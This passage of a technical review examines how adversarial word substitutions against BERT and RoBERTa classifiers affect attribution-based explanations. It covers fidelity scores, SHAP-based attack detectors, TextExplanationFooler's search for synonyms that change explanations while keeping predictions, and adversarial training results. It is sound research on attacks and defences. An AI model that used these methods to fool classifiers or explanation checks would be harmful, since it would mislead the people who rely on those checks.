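The invented classifiers A and B from the fidelity example show how large this effect can be. Suppose an attacker changes "a warm and funny film" to "a warm and droll film", and A now classifies it as negative. If the attribution ranks "droll" first, masking it leaves "a warm and [blank] film", the same text that remained after masking "funny" in the clean version. A's probability of "positive" for that text was 0.70. The prediction therefore changes back after one of the five words is masked, so fidelity is 0.8, up from 0.6 on the clean text. If "droll" also makes B predict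 "negative", masking it raises B's probability of "positive" to 0.80, and B's fidelity rises from 0 to 0.8.

The same reasoning works for longer texts. Suppose the attack swaps $k$ of the $N$ tokens one for one and the attribution ranks those $k$ tokens first. After $k$ steps of masking, the attacked text and the clean text are identical. If the model still gives the clean text its original class without those $k$ words, then

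$$\text{fidelity of the attacked text} \geq 1 - \frac{k}{N}$$

TextFooler changed 16.7 percent of the words in the short film reviews that Jin and colleagues used, which puts the bound at about 83 percent. This is close to the 87.9 percent that Crothers and colleagues measured for BERT on SST-2, but the comparison is rough because the models and the exact collections of reviews differ.

The bound fails when masking the word misleads the model just as the attack does. In the Chávez news report, masking "vote" misled BERT just as the swap to "election" did, so masking "election" would not restore the original class. Toxic comments may often behave this way. If an attacker misspells an insult so that the model classifies the comment as harmless, the comment still looks harmless when the misspelling is masked. This could be one reason fidelity on Civil Comments stayed low for RoBERTa, at 13.5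 to 20.5 percent, even on attacked texts.

It may also be relevant to the climate tweets. RoBERTa had the highest clean fidelity of all eight models there, so it probably already relied on a few important words. Crothers and colleagues suggest that the attacks interfered with those words and left the attributions spread more evenly over the rest. Also, if a model changes its prediction as soon as it loses one or two words, masking the altered word often won't restore the original class. Either explanation would account for the three exceptions, and both could be true.

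Higher fidelity scores do not mean that the explanations of attacked texts are better. In the "droll" example, the attribution method did equally well on the clean and the attacked text, since it put the most important word first in both. The score rose because the attacker had produced a text in which one word mattered more than all the others. The benchmark also contains only successful attacks, and attacks probably succeed more often where the model was already unsure, which alone would raise fidelity.

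Crothers and colleagues prefer to interpret the fidelity scores as a description of the attacks. BERT had higher fidelity than RoBERTa on attacked texts in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, which they take to mean that successful attacks on these BERT models depended on fewer words. They propose calling the quantity "sensitivity to iterative masking" instead of faithfulness.

### Using attributions to detect attacks

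If altered words get unusual scores, a second program can use those scores to detect an attack. Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022) trained such a detector on SHAP scores in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, adapting a technique from computer vision. The detector outperformed the previous best method on two benchmarks and needed few training examples. In some cases it also worked on a dataset it hadn't been trained on.

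*That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) uses a simpler signal. It removes each word in turn and records how far the originally predicted class stays ahead of the highest-scoring other class. A negative value means that removing the word changes the prediction. Negative values made the detector more likely to flag a text as attacked, and the three words with the most extreme values influenced it most. This fits the mechanism that Crothers and colleagues describe, because replacing two or three words was enough to fool the classifier for most sentences. *TextShield* (2023) uses word importance to correct attacked sentences as well as to flag them.

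A more recent detector gives a reason to doubt that the altered words alone explain why models respond differently to attacked texts. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a newer model of the same general kind, on three datasets and three attacks. They ranked the words of each text, masked each of the top 20 in turn, and measured how far the model's internal representation of the whole text moved. On average it moved 1.89 times as far for attacked texts as for clean ones, but the ratio was almost the same, 1.88, when they picked the 20 words at random.

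So removing any word from an attacked text may change the classifier's output more than it would for an unaltered text, perhaps because the attacked text lies close to the boundary between two classes. Masking words in random order might then produce some of the extra fidelity seen in the 2023 experiment, and comparing the two orders on the same attacked texts would show how much. The random result also has a limit. A typical item in AG News, one of the three datasets, has about 45 words, so 20 random words will usually include several of the altered ones.

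The ranking of words still affected detection. On news items classified by RoBERTa, the detector was right 72 to 78 percent of the time with randomly chosen words and 85 to 90 percent with words ranked by gradient size. Gradients were also better than attention at finding the altered words. For attacks that swap whole words, detection worked better where the ranking found more of the altered words (correlation 0.65).

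*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) reverses the detection approach by using attacks to evaluate attributions. It takes texts that the classifier mislabels after an attack and checks how well the highest-scored words match the substituted ones. This test is useful because the researcher knows which words the attacker changed. But the wrong prediction also depends on the unaltered words, so an attribution that gives them some credit may be right.

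All these detectors are designed for attackers who target only the prediction. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that force a chosen wrong class while keeping the explanation close to that of the original class. The attacks worked on four datasets of time series, such as heart recordings. Text is harder to attack this way because words can't change by tiny amounts, but an attacker who can query the explanation could search for word substitutions that meet both conditions. A normal-looking attribution is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the text.

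### Adversarial sensitivity

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, turn attacks into a test of faithfulness that doesn't involve removing words. Their argument is that a model which gives two similar texts different classes must have reasoned differently about them, so a faithful explanation should differ too. They call the size of that difference adversarial sensitivity. For a text $x$ and its attacked version $x'$, with attributions $W_x$ and $W_{x'}$, it is

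$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau(W_x, W_{x'}) + 1}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is a rank correlation. The value is 0 when both attributions rank the words identically, 0.5 when the rankings are unrelated and 1 when one is the reverse of the other. An attack can change how a text splits into tokens, so Manna and Sett use a version of Kendall's rank correlation that copes with items missing from one list.

Manna and Sett fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of it, on SST-2, AG News and a set of tweets with and without hate speech. Then they attacked each model in three ways. One attack swaps words for synonyms under slightly modified TextFooler rules, and another misspells words as DeepWordBug does. The third changes names, places and numbers, which shouldn't affect the class. They kept only examples that the model misclassified with a confidence of at least 70 percent. They avoided attacks that use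 gradients because these might favour explanations that also use gradients.

They compared six explanation methods: LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, integrated gradients, and versions of the last two that multiply by the input. The formula for integrated gradients given earlier already contains that multiplication, so "integrated gradients × input" is probably the standard method and the other a stripped-down variant. These are the results for BERT on SST-2:

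| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Sensitivity: synonyms | Sensitivity: misspellings | Sensitivity: names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
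| Integrated gradients × input | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

Manna and Sett combined several columns into one ranking by looking for the order that disagrees least with them. By sensitivity, integrated gradients × input ranked first, followed by LIME, SHAP, gradient × input, integrated gradients and the plain gradient. By the removal-based scores, LIME ranked first, followed by SHAP, integrated gradients × input, the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

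Every method's rank differs between the two lists by one or two positions, and the rank correlation is about 0.66. The scores of some individual methods differ more sharply. On the tweets, the plain gradient reached a comprehensiveness of 0.78 for BERT, but its sensitivity stayed between 0.07 and 0.17. Gradient × input showed the opposite pattern, with a comprehensiveness of 0.21 and a sensitivity above 0.7. LIME and SHAP did well on both kinds of test throughout.

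Manna and Sett present sensitivity as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and mean it mainly for rejecting unfaithful methods. It may not be reliable even for that, because random attribution scores, which are completely unfaithful, would get about 0.5. This is well above the result for the plain gradient and level with that for the stripped-down integrated gradients.

The values above 0.5 are also higher than the argument requires. A sensitivity of 0.86 corresponds to a rank correlation of -0.72, so LIME's ranking after the attack was close to the reverse of the ranking before it. This can happen automatically in a task with two classes, because the probability of "negative" is one minus the probability of "positive", so a word that counts 0.3 towards "positive" counts -0.3 towards "negative". When the prediction changes and the attribution explains the new class, the signs flip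 and the order of the unaltered words reverses, even if each of them affects the model exactly as before.

Plain gradients usually measure only the size of a word's effect and have no sign to flip, so they would score low even if they were accurate. On AG News, which has four classes, the signs need not flip in this way. Manna and Sett found that every method except the plain gradient was less sensitive there, with LIME at 0.54 to 0.68 for BERT. This would be expected if sign changes account for much of the score elsewhere.

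Low sensitivity doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either. If an attacker changes the class predicted by a linear classifier that adds up one weight per word, and does so by swapping a single word, the other words contribute exactly what they did before. An attribution that reports the size of each contribution should change for only one word, and the ranking of the words may hardly change. The model has used different evidence, as Manna and Sett say it must, but their argument doesn't establish how much the ranking should change.

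The experiment's results also call for some caution. The tweet models were right only 51.7 and 54.3 percent of the time on a two-class task. The attack on names and numbers seldom succeeded, so the averages in the last column of the table probably come from few texts.

### Attacks that keep the prediction and change the explanation

TextExplanationFooler, from Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, searches for a text that looks the same, gets the same class and has a very different attribution. With $A$ for the attribution and $F$ for the predicted class, it looks for

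$$s_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\tilde{s}}\; d\bigl[A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad F(\tilde{s}) = F(s)$$

The distance $d$ has the same form as in adversarial sensitivity, but uses the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two lists of scores.

The search resembles TextFooler's, but it aims to change the attribution rather than the predicted class. The program blanks out each word in turn and ranks the words by how much this changes the attribution. It then works through them in that order, skipping stop words, and tries up to 15 synonyms with the same part of speech for each. It keeps the synonym that changes the attribution most without changing the predicted class, and stops when it has replaced a set share of the words, at most 40 percent. The attack needs the model's outputs and explanations but no access to its internals.

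Ivankay and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets and six kinds of network, three related to BERT and three older and smaller. They explained the predictions with plain gradients, integrated gradients and attention. In one example, a news item about a Romanian air base, the model's confidence in the class "world" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the correlation between the integrated gradients before and after the attack was -0.07. For a film review, the correlation was 0.18.

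The attack lowered the correlation more than random synonym swaps did in every combination of dataset, network and explanation method. No kind of network was clearly more resistant for either gradient method, though attention scores held up better in BERT and its relatives than in the older networks. The choice of synonym mattered more than the choice of word, since picking words at random and replacing them with the most damaging synonyms worked nearly as well as the full attack. The altered texts also changed the explanations of other models and other methods, but to a lesser extent. Ivankay and colleagues also compiled a fixed list of replacements, such as "decent" for "good" and "avowed" for "said", that lowered the correlation without any queries to the model under attack.

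Some of the replacements aren't synonyms. In the news item, the program changed "rumsfeld" to "clinton", and in the review it changed "power" to "wattage". One would expect a model to treat the names of two politicians differently, so a changed explanation is less surprising here than the correlation makes it seem.

A second attack, from Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, tries to fix this. TransformerExplanationAttack takes its replacements from a language model that fills in blanks, so they suit the sentence around them. It also comes with a measure that takes account of how much the text has changed:

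$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde{s}} \frac{d\bigl[A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\bigr]}{d_s(\tilde{s}, s)}$$

Here $d_s$ is the distance between the two texts, for instance in meaning or in the loss of fluency. A high $k$ means that a small change to the text produced a large change in the explanation, so high values indicate low stability. Three examples compare the two attacks:

| Original text | Correlation after TextExplanationFooler | Correlation after TransformerExplanationAttack | $k$, in the same order |
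|---|---|---|---|
| News item on an American football match | 0.22 | 0.02 | 3.4 and 14.9 |
| "press the delete key" | 0.60 | -0.05 | 1.1 and 30 |
| News item on a wireless chip | 0.28 | 0.27 | 4 and 20 |

In "press the delete key", a scathing film review, the older attack replaced "press" with "newspaper" and the newer one replaced it with "hit". The review has only four words, so one changed score can shift the correlation a lot, which makes this example weak evidence about longer texts. Averaged over different shares of replaced words, the newer attack raised $k$ by 30 to 50 percent for most models when $d_s$ measured meaning, and by 50 to 150 percent when it measured fluency. However, a higher $k$ does not always mean a larger change in the explanation. In the item on the wireless chip, both attacks reached the same correlation, and $k$ was five times as high for the newer attack only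 because it changed the text less.

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) applies these attacks to models that process images and text together. The attacks again change the explanation while keeping the prediction the same.

### When a changed explanation is still accurate

Ivankay and colleagues conclude from their results that the explanations they tested lack faithfulness. They assume, following Jacovi and Goldberg, that if a model gives similar texts the same prediction, its reasoning about them was similar. Under this assumption, two very different explanations of those predictions can't both be right.

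Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that a changed attribution isn't necessarily unfaithful, because the model's reasons may have changed too. Attacks on predictions already show that a tiny edit can substantially change how a model uses a text. Requiring the predicted class to stay the same does little to rule this out, because there are few classes. With two classes, a model that reasoned at random would still give the same answer half the time.

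The wireless chip item shows how loose the requirement is. Under both attacks, the model predicted the same class, but its confidence in that class rose from 0.78 to 0.95, so its response to the text clearly changed.

To test their argument, Ju and colleagues built a two-part model whose evidence they could observe without an attribution method. An extractor selects about 20 percent of the words in a text, and a classifier sees only those words. If the extractor selects different words, the prediction must rest on different evidence. They attacked this model with a modified TextFooler that tried to change the selection while keeping the predicted class. When comparing selections, they counted a synonym as the same word as the one it replaced.

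When the attack replaced 10 percent of the words, 31.8 percent of the SST-2 texts had an attacked version in which the extractor's selection had no overlap with the original selection. When it replaced 20 percent, the share rose to 50.5 percent. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.32 with 10 percent replaced and 0.18 with 20 percent. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the extractor selected 40 percent of the words and the overlap was higher, between 0.37 and 0.52.

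This is good evidence that a model can keep its prediction but base it on different words. It doesn't show how often that happens in an ordinary BERT classifier. The extractor either keeps or drops each word, so a small shift in its internal scores can remove a word from the evidence entirely. An ordinary classifier always receives every word, and its reliance on each one can shift gradually.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect explanations to change more abruptly than predictions. Many networks consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, describes the consequence: the output of such a network is made up of flat, tilted pieces, and the gradient is constant on each piece. A small step across the edge between two pieces hardly changes the output but can change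 the gradient completely. (BERT uses a smoothed version of these units, so its gradient changes quickly instead of jumping.)

Suppose a model outputs the larger of two inputs. If the inputs change from 1.00 and 0.99 to 0.99 and 1.00, the output stays at 1.00, but the gradient shifts all the credit from the first input to the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero do the same. Shapley values, which measure a different property of the function, barely change, from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.495 and 0.505. By the tests of TextExplanationFooler, the gradient is fragile here, even though it correctly describes the function's slope at both points.

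Users may still have good reason to want stable explanations. If two nearly identical patient notes get the same diagnosis but different highlighted words, a doctor will find the explanations hard to use, even if both are accurate. In that case the problem lies in the model, and switching to a more stable attribution method would hide it.

### Noise and the choice of similarity measure

Some of the measured instability comes from the explanation method rather than from the attack or the classifier. LIME uses randomly altered copies of a text, so running it twice on the same text can give two different word rankings. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) introduced an attack on LIME and found that LIME is inherently unstable on text, but left open how much of this instability is due to the classifier.

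Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, showed that whether an attack counts as successful also depends on how one compares two rankings. They attacked LIME explanations of a DistilBERT classifier on short tweets and on descriptions of medical symptoms. An attack succeeded if it pushed the similarity between the old and new explanations below a threshold of 30, 40, 50 or 60 percent. With the measure they call Kendall's tau, 95 to 100 percent of the attacks succeeded. With rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to agreement near the top of the rankings, 0 to 40 percent did.

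The version of Kendall's tau used by Burger and colleagues counts the positions at which two lists have different words. If one new word enters at the top, every other word moves down a place and every position counts as changed. Burger and colleagues attribute the near-perfect attack success rate under this measure to LIME's sampling noise, with little contribution from the altered words. In one example, "vomit" became "puked" and "lot" became "lots" in a patient's description of heartburn. The similarity between the explanations before and after these changes ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure.

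This makes it hard to compare results across papers. Ju and colleagues cite an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, who lowered the rank correlation for both LIME and integrated gradients by over 20 percent while changing fewer than 10 percent of the words on average. LIME relies on random sampling, so part of such a drop could occur even if the text didn't change. This objection doesn't apply to integrated gradients, which involve no random sampling. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) argues that researchers should also consider how much of the text an attack has to change, since an explanation that can be altered with one or two substitutions is worse than one that needs many.

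A removal test could help distinguish a change in the model's reasons from a failure of the attribution method. The test would mask words in the altered text twice, once following the importance ranking from its own explanation and once following the ranking from the original text's explanation, with each substituted word taking the rank of the word it replaced. If the altered text's own ranking lowers the model's confidence much faster, the model now relies on different words and the new explanation reflects that. If the original ranking lowers confidence as fast or faster, the attack has probably caused the attribution method to fail.

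Ju and colleagues propose testing the stability of an attribution method on a model whose reasons for its predictions are less likely to shift, such as one with adversarial training, and leaving out low-confidence predictions. A large change in the explanation would then be stronger evidence against the method.

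## Faithfulness scores before and after adversarial training

Unlike an attack, which changes only the text, adversarial training changes the classifier, so researchers measure its effect by computing the same faithfulness score for an ordinary and a robust model. In 2021 Yoo and Qi reported that adversarial training raises the score. In 2023 Crothers and colleagues made a larger comparison with a different score and concluded that adversarial training has no consistent effect, although their results differ clearly between datasets.

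### AOPC after A2T training

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* introduced A2T ("attacking to training") as a quick way to generate adversarial examples. A2T ranks words by the size of the loss gradient at each word's embedding, which takes one forward and backward pass, whereas TextFooler ranks them by deleting one word at a time. Going down this ranking, A2T tries each word's 20 nearest neighbours in a set of synonym embeddings and changes at most 10 percent of the words. In a timing test, A2T took 5,988 seconds and TextFooler took 17,268. A variant, A2T-MLM, instead uses substitutes that BERT predicts for a missing word.

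Yoo and Qi trained each robust model for one pass on ordinary texts and three passes with adversarial examples added. For 1,000 test texts per dataset, they ranked the words with LIME, deleted the highest-ranked ones and computed AOPC. They also trained models on extra non-adversarial texts, some made by back-translation, which translates an English text into German and back, and others by SSMBA, which corrupts a text and repairs it with a language model. The table gives AOPC in percentage points. MR is a set of short film reviews.

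| Training | BERT: IMDB | BERT: MR | BERT: Yelp | RoBERTa: IMDB | RoBERTa: MR | RoBERTa: Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 | 0.35 | 0.01 | -1.09 |
| A2T | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 | 0.43 | 0.45 | -1.01 |
| A2T-MLM | 9.12 | 32.17 | 11.14 | 0.09 | -0.12 | -1.13 |
| SSMBA | 7.21 | 32.21 | 10.94 | 0.26 | 0.05 | -0.43 |
| Back-translation | 6.02 | 0.39 | 11.10 | -0.04 | 0.05 | -1.06 |

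After A2T training, BERT's AOPC rose by 2.96 points on IMDB, 0.82 on MR and 0.40 on Yelp. SSMBA and back-translation lowered it on all three datasets, so extra training text alone doesn't explain the rise.

Only the IMDB rise looks large compared with the likely noise. If the drop in confidence has a standard deviation of 20 points across texts, an average over 1,000 texts has a standard error of about 0.6 points, roughly the size of the changes on MR and Yelp. Yoo and Qi trained each model three times with different random seeds, but their AOPC table gives one number per model and no measure of spread. LIME's random sampling also adds some noise.

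A2T-MLM lowered AOPC in five of six cases, possibly because of its substitutes. They come from a language model, which predicts words that fit the sentence but may change its meaning. For example, it might replace "funny" with "boring" in "a warm and funny film", and the new text would enter the training set still labeled "positive". A model trained on such texts would learn to give less weight to words like "funny" and "boring", so deleting them would reduce its confidence less. Yoo and Qi attribute this variant's lower accuracy to substitutes that change meaning, but they did not check whether the same substitutes also lower AOPC.

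AOPC moved in the same direction as accuracy in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was BERT on IMDB with A2T-MLM. A2T raised accuracy on clean texts for both models on all three datasets, while A2T-MLM lowered it in every case. The accuracy changes are small, at most 1.6 percentage points, and the six AOPC changes for RoBERTa are tiny. Still, AOPC may partly reflect how well a model has learned the task. AOPC was less closely related to robustness. On Yelp, for example, A2T-MLM training cut the success rate of its own attack on BERT from 47.1 to 27.9 percent, but AOPC fell.

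A2T training also moved BERT's internal representation of an attacked text closer to that of the original for all six attacks that Yoo and Qi tried. On IMDB, however, the trained model reacted more to deleted words than the model without A2T training, and so scored higher. Resistance to synonym swaps evidently does not always carry over to deletion. This fits the earlier example of a model that learns to give "hilarious" the same weight as "funny" and still depends on a single word.

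### RoBERTa's scores near zero

RoBERTa's AOPC stayed between -1.13 and 0.45 under every kind of training. A negative value means that deleting the words LIME ranked highest raised the model's confidence on average. Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT.

The paper's table makes this doubtful. BERT trained with back-translated texts scored 0.39 on MR, as low as RoBERTa, while ordinary BERT scored 33.43, although the two BERT models differ in accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. Extra paraphrases are unlikely to have made BERT impossible to explain. A misprint or a fault in the explanation or scoring seems more likely.

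Other measurements of RoBERTa are well above zero. When Crothers and colleagues measured fidelity, RoBERTa came close to BERT on the short film reviews in SST-2 and scored higher than BERT on climate tweets. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) reports on a RoBERTa classifier that sorts bank customers' questions into 77 classes. Removing the most important words from a question cut the classifier's confidence by 57 percent on average.

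A classifier's pretrained weights also affect its score. In a later version of the fidelity study, Crothers et al. compared classifiers built on RoBERTa with classifiers built on FairBERTa, a fairness-optimised relative. The FairBERTa classifiers consistently scored lower, though they classified texts about equally well. Classifiers built on BERT-CDA, a fairness-optimised relative of BERT, tended to score higher than those built on BERT. If changing the starting weights can move the score in either direction, a gap between BERT and RoBERTa is weak evidence about how well people can explain either model. The RoBERTa half of Yoo and Qi's table is therefore weak evidence about the effect of adversarial training. Of the three remaining comparisons, all on BERT, only one shows a sizeable rise.

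### Fidelity of 32 robust models

Crothers and colleagues trained 32 robust models, one for each combination of four datasets, two kinds of model and four attacks. Half of each training set was ordinary texts, and the other half was attacked texts from the benchmark they had used for their attack experiments. These attacked texts stayed fixed during training, whereas A2T generates new ones against the current model before each pass. For each combination, the researchers searched for the best learning rate, weight decay and number of passes, and kept the model with the highest F1 score, a measure of accuracy, on held-out data.

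The table shows fidelity on clean texts, in percent. Each of the last four columns names the attack used in training.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary model | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | Genetic attack | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 49.1 | 49.9 | 45.4 | 46.4 | 47.9 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 47.6 | 42.0 | 47.7 |
| BERT, climate tweets | 67.8 | 65.8 | 69.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
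| RoBERTa, climate tweets | 72.2 | 72.4 | 68.8 | 72.3 | 69.7 |
| BERT, Wikipedia | 30.4 | 64.3 | 62.8 | 41.2 | 62.4 |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia | 11.8 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 28.0 | 61.3 |
| BERT, Civil Comments | 10.3 | 80.5 | 47.6 | 41.7 | 32.1 |
| RoBERTa, Civil Comments | 5.0 | 84.6 | 77.0 | 60.3 | 86.9 |

On the two toxicity datasets, fidelity rose in all 16 cases, by 10.8 to 81.9 points and by 44 on average. On film reviews and climate tweets, it rose in seven cases and fell in nine, always by less than 4 points.

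Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) saw no consistent effect across datasets in these results. In *Faithful to Whom?*, the first version of *Robust Infidelity*, they concluded that adversarial training has no straightforward relationship with sensitivity to masking, despite the earlier indications from Yoo and Qi. That is correct for all four datasets taken together. But the effect appears in every toxicity case and in none of the others, which is not random scatter across 32 models, and the dataset predicts it much better than the attack or the kind of model does. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2022) had already found, with four attribution methods and eight datasets, that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task.

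The two teams hardly disagree on short film reviews. AOPC rose by 0.82 points for Yoo and Qi's BERT on MR, and fidelity changed by -3.7 to +0.8 points for the robust BERT models of Crothers and colleagues on SST-2. Both results are compatible with no effect. The larger study included no long reviews, so the IMDB result cannot be compared with it.

### Why masking changes more toxicity predictions

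Fidelity combines two quantities. Let $u$ be the share of texts whose predicted class never changes under masking, and let $m$ be the average share of tokens that have to go before it changes in the remaining texts. A text that never changes contributes zero, so

$$\text{Fidelity} = (1-u)(1-m)$$

Crothers and colleagues report $u$ for the ordinary models, which makes it possible to work out $m$:

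| Ordinary model | Never changes ($u$) | Fidelity | Tokens masked where the class changes ($m$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 35.0% | 49.1% | 24% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 35.5% | 45.5% | 29% |
| BERT, climate tweets | 5.5% | 67.8% | 28% |
| RoBERTa, climate tweets | 14.0% | 72.2% | 16% |
| BERT, Wikipedia | 9.0% | 30.4% | 67% |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia | 86.0% | 11.8% | 16% |
| BERT, Civil Comments | 88.0% | 10.3% | 14% |
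| RoBERTa, Civil Comments | 94.0% | 5.0% | 17% |

On Civil Comments, the ordinary models scored badly because masking didn't change the predicted class in 88 and 94 percent of the comments. Where the prediction did change, masking about a sixth of the tokens was enough, so the low scores didn't come from attributions that ranked the words badly.

For RoBERTa on Civil Comments, HotFlip training raised the share of predictions that masking could change from 6 percent to at least 86.9 percent, because a fidelity of 86.9 percent requires the class to change in at least that share of texts. For BERT on Wikipedia comments, masking could already change 91 percent of predictions before adversarial training, so the main effect of training was that predictions changed with less masking.

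The rise looks worrying given the class balance. After HotFlip training, RoBERTa's fidelity on the Wikipedia comments was 61.3 percent, so its prediction changed on at least that share of them. If the sample has the same balance as the validation set, only about 9 percent of its comments are toxic, so more than half of all the comments must be harmless ones that the robust model classified as toxic once enough words were blanked out.

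Those changes are errors, because the texts keep their true class after masking. According to the theory section, robust models should lose fidelity on such texts. Fidelity rose instead, which means that the models became easier to fool by masking while they were being trained to resist another attack. A developer who took the higher fidelity as a sign of better explanations would favor models with this new weakness.

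One possible explanation is that the training mix taught the models to treat damaged text as a sign of toxicity. If most of the attacked comments were toxic ones disguised to look harmless, then misspellings and odd substitutions would have appeared with the label "toxic" in half of the training set. The models might then treat a few masked words as the same kind of damage. Such a model would switch quickly to "toxic" as words in a harmless comment are masked, and would keep predicting "toxic" however much of an attacked comment is masked.

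Some results match this closely. After HotFlip training, RoBERTa's fidelity on Civil Comments was 86.9 percent for clean comments and 1.0 percent for attacked ones. After DeepWordBug training, BERT's was 80.5 and 8.9 percent. Other results don't match, such as BERT's after TextFooler training, which were 47.6 percent for clean comments and 80.7 percent for attacked ones. Masking words at random would be a useful test, since a model that reacts to any blank should change its prediction about as fast when words are masked in random order as when they are masked in order of attribution.

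### Attacked texts after training

But the same models' fidelity does not rise uniformly on attacked texts. The table gives the score after training and, in brackets, the change from the ordinary model's score on the same kind of attack.

| Model and dataset | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | Genetic attack | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 59.7 (-9.3) | 77.5 (-10.4) | 66.2 (-13.6) | 69.5 (-7.6) |
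| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 65.2 (-2.8) | 74.2 (-3.2) | 54.5 (-2.2) | 39.9 (-17.7) |
| BERT, climate tweets | 79.7 (-2.1) | 70.8 (-9.8) | 83.4 (-3.7) | 79.6 (-7.0) |
| RoBERTa, climate tweets | 79.4 (+24.2) | 77.2 (+4.1) | 86.5 (+34.6) | 79.8 (+31.9) |
| BERT, Wikipedia | 36.2 (-34.1) | 47.5 (-26.6) | 86.0 (+7.1) | 60.8 (-18.5) |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia | 48.3 (+6.0) | 52.0 (-1.3) | 57.9 (+6.8) | 24.1 (-29.4) |
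| BERT, Civil Comments | 8.9 (-9.9) | 80.7 (+46.6) | 75.2 (+43.4) | 59.9 (+12.6) |
| RoBERTa, Civil Comments | 25.3 (+11.8) | 20.1 (+0.9) | 40.0 (+19.9) | 1.0 (-19.5) |

After adversarial training, 13 scores rose and 19 fell. The film reviews are the easiest to interpret because all eight of their scores fell. If a robust model classifies an attacked review correctly, there is no wrong prediction for masking to undo, so its fidelity should move towards the level for clean reviews. BERT's average score fell towards that level, from 78 to 68 percent, but remained well above the 45 to 50 percent that the same models reached on clean reviews.

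RoBERTa's scores on climate tweets moved in the opposite direction. Its attacked tweets had been the only exception to the pattern of attacks raising fidelity, and after adversarial training they scored between 77 and 87 percent. On the toxicity datasets, the changes range from -34.1 to +46.6 points with no obvious pattern, which fits Crothers and colleagues' interpretation that there is no consistent effect.

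### Sample size and single training runs

Crothers and colleagues computed their scores on 1,600 texts, about 200 for each combination of model and dataset. Each text's fidelity lies between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation across texts can't exceed 0.5. An average over 200 texts therefore has a standard error of at most 3.5 points, and the difference between two independent averages has one of at most 5 points. By this measure, none of the changes on clean film reviews and climate tweets differs clearly from zero. The smallest rise on the toxicity datasets, 10.8 points, is just over twice the maximum standard error, and most of the other rises exceed that error by much more.

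This calculation accounts only for variation from the choice of texts. Retraining the same model from different random starting weights could also change the score. Crothers and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with the same design and similar accuracy got dramatically different faithfulness scores when they started from different weights. Their own experiment has only one training run per combination, so the results don't show how much a robust model's score of 84.6 or 32.1 percent would change in a second run.

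The 16 rises on the toxicity datasets should strictly be counted as four results, because the four robust models in each row of the table are compared with the same ordinary model. If that model happened to score unusually low, all four comparisons would show a rise. Each of the four ordinary models scored lower than its robust versions, which would happen by chance about one time in 16 if there were no real effect. The size of the changes, particularly on Civil Comments, makes chance a less likely explanation than that figure suggests, but three or four training runs per model would have settled the question.

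The cause of the differences in faithfulness is also uncertain. The researchers tuned the training settings separately for each robust model, so these models may differ from the ordinary ones in more than their exposure to attacks. The attacked half of the training data may also have changed the balance between the classes. A fair control would be a model trained with the same settings on the same number of unaltered texts, with the same class balance. SSMBA and back-translation serve roughly as this control in Yoo and Qi's experiment.

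### REGEX: smoothing the model and guiding its attention

Some researchers train for robustness with better explanations as the stated aim. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, presented REGEX, which adds three penalties to the ordinary loss $L$. With $x$ for the embedded text, $f$ for the model's output and $\theta$ for its parameters, the total is

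$$\lambda_1 L + \lambda_2\bigl(\|\nabla_x L\|_2 + \|\theta\|_2\bigr) + \lambda_3 \max_{\delta}\, \ell\bigl(f(x+\delta), f(x)\bigr) + \lambda_4 L_{\text{guide}}$$

where the $\lambda$ values set the balance. The second term penalises steep gradients, so that small changes to the embeddings have little effect on the loss, and it also keeps the parameters small. The third is virtual adversarial training. It looks for the small shift $\delta$ that changes the model's output most and penalises that change. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, it compares the shifted output with the model's own output on the unshifted text, so this term doesn't need the correct class.

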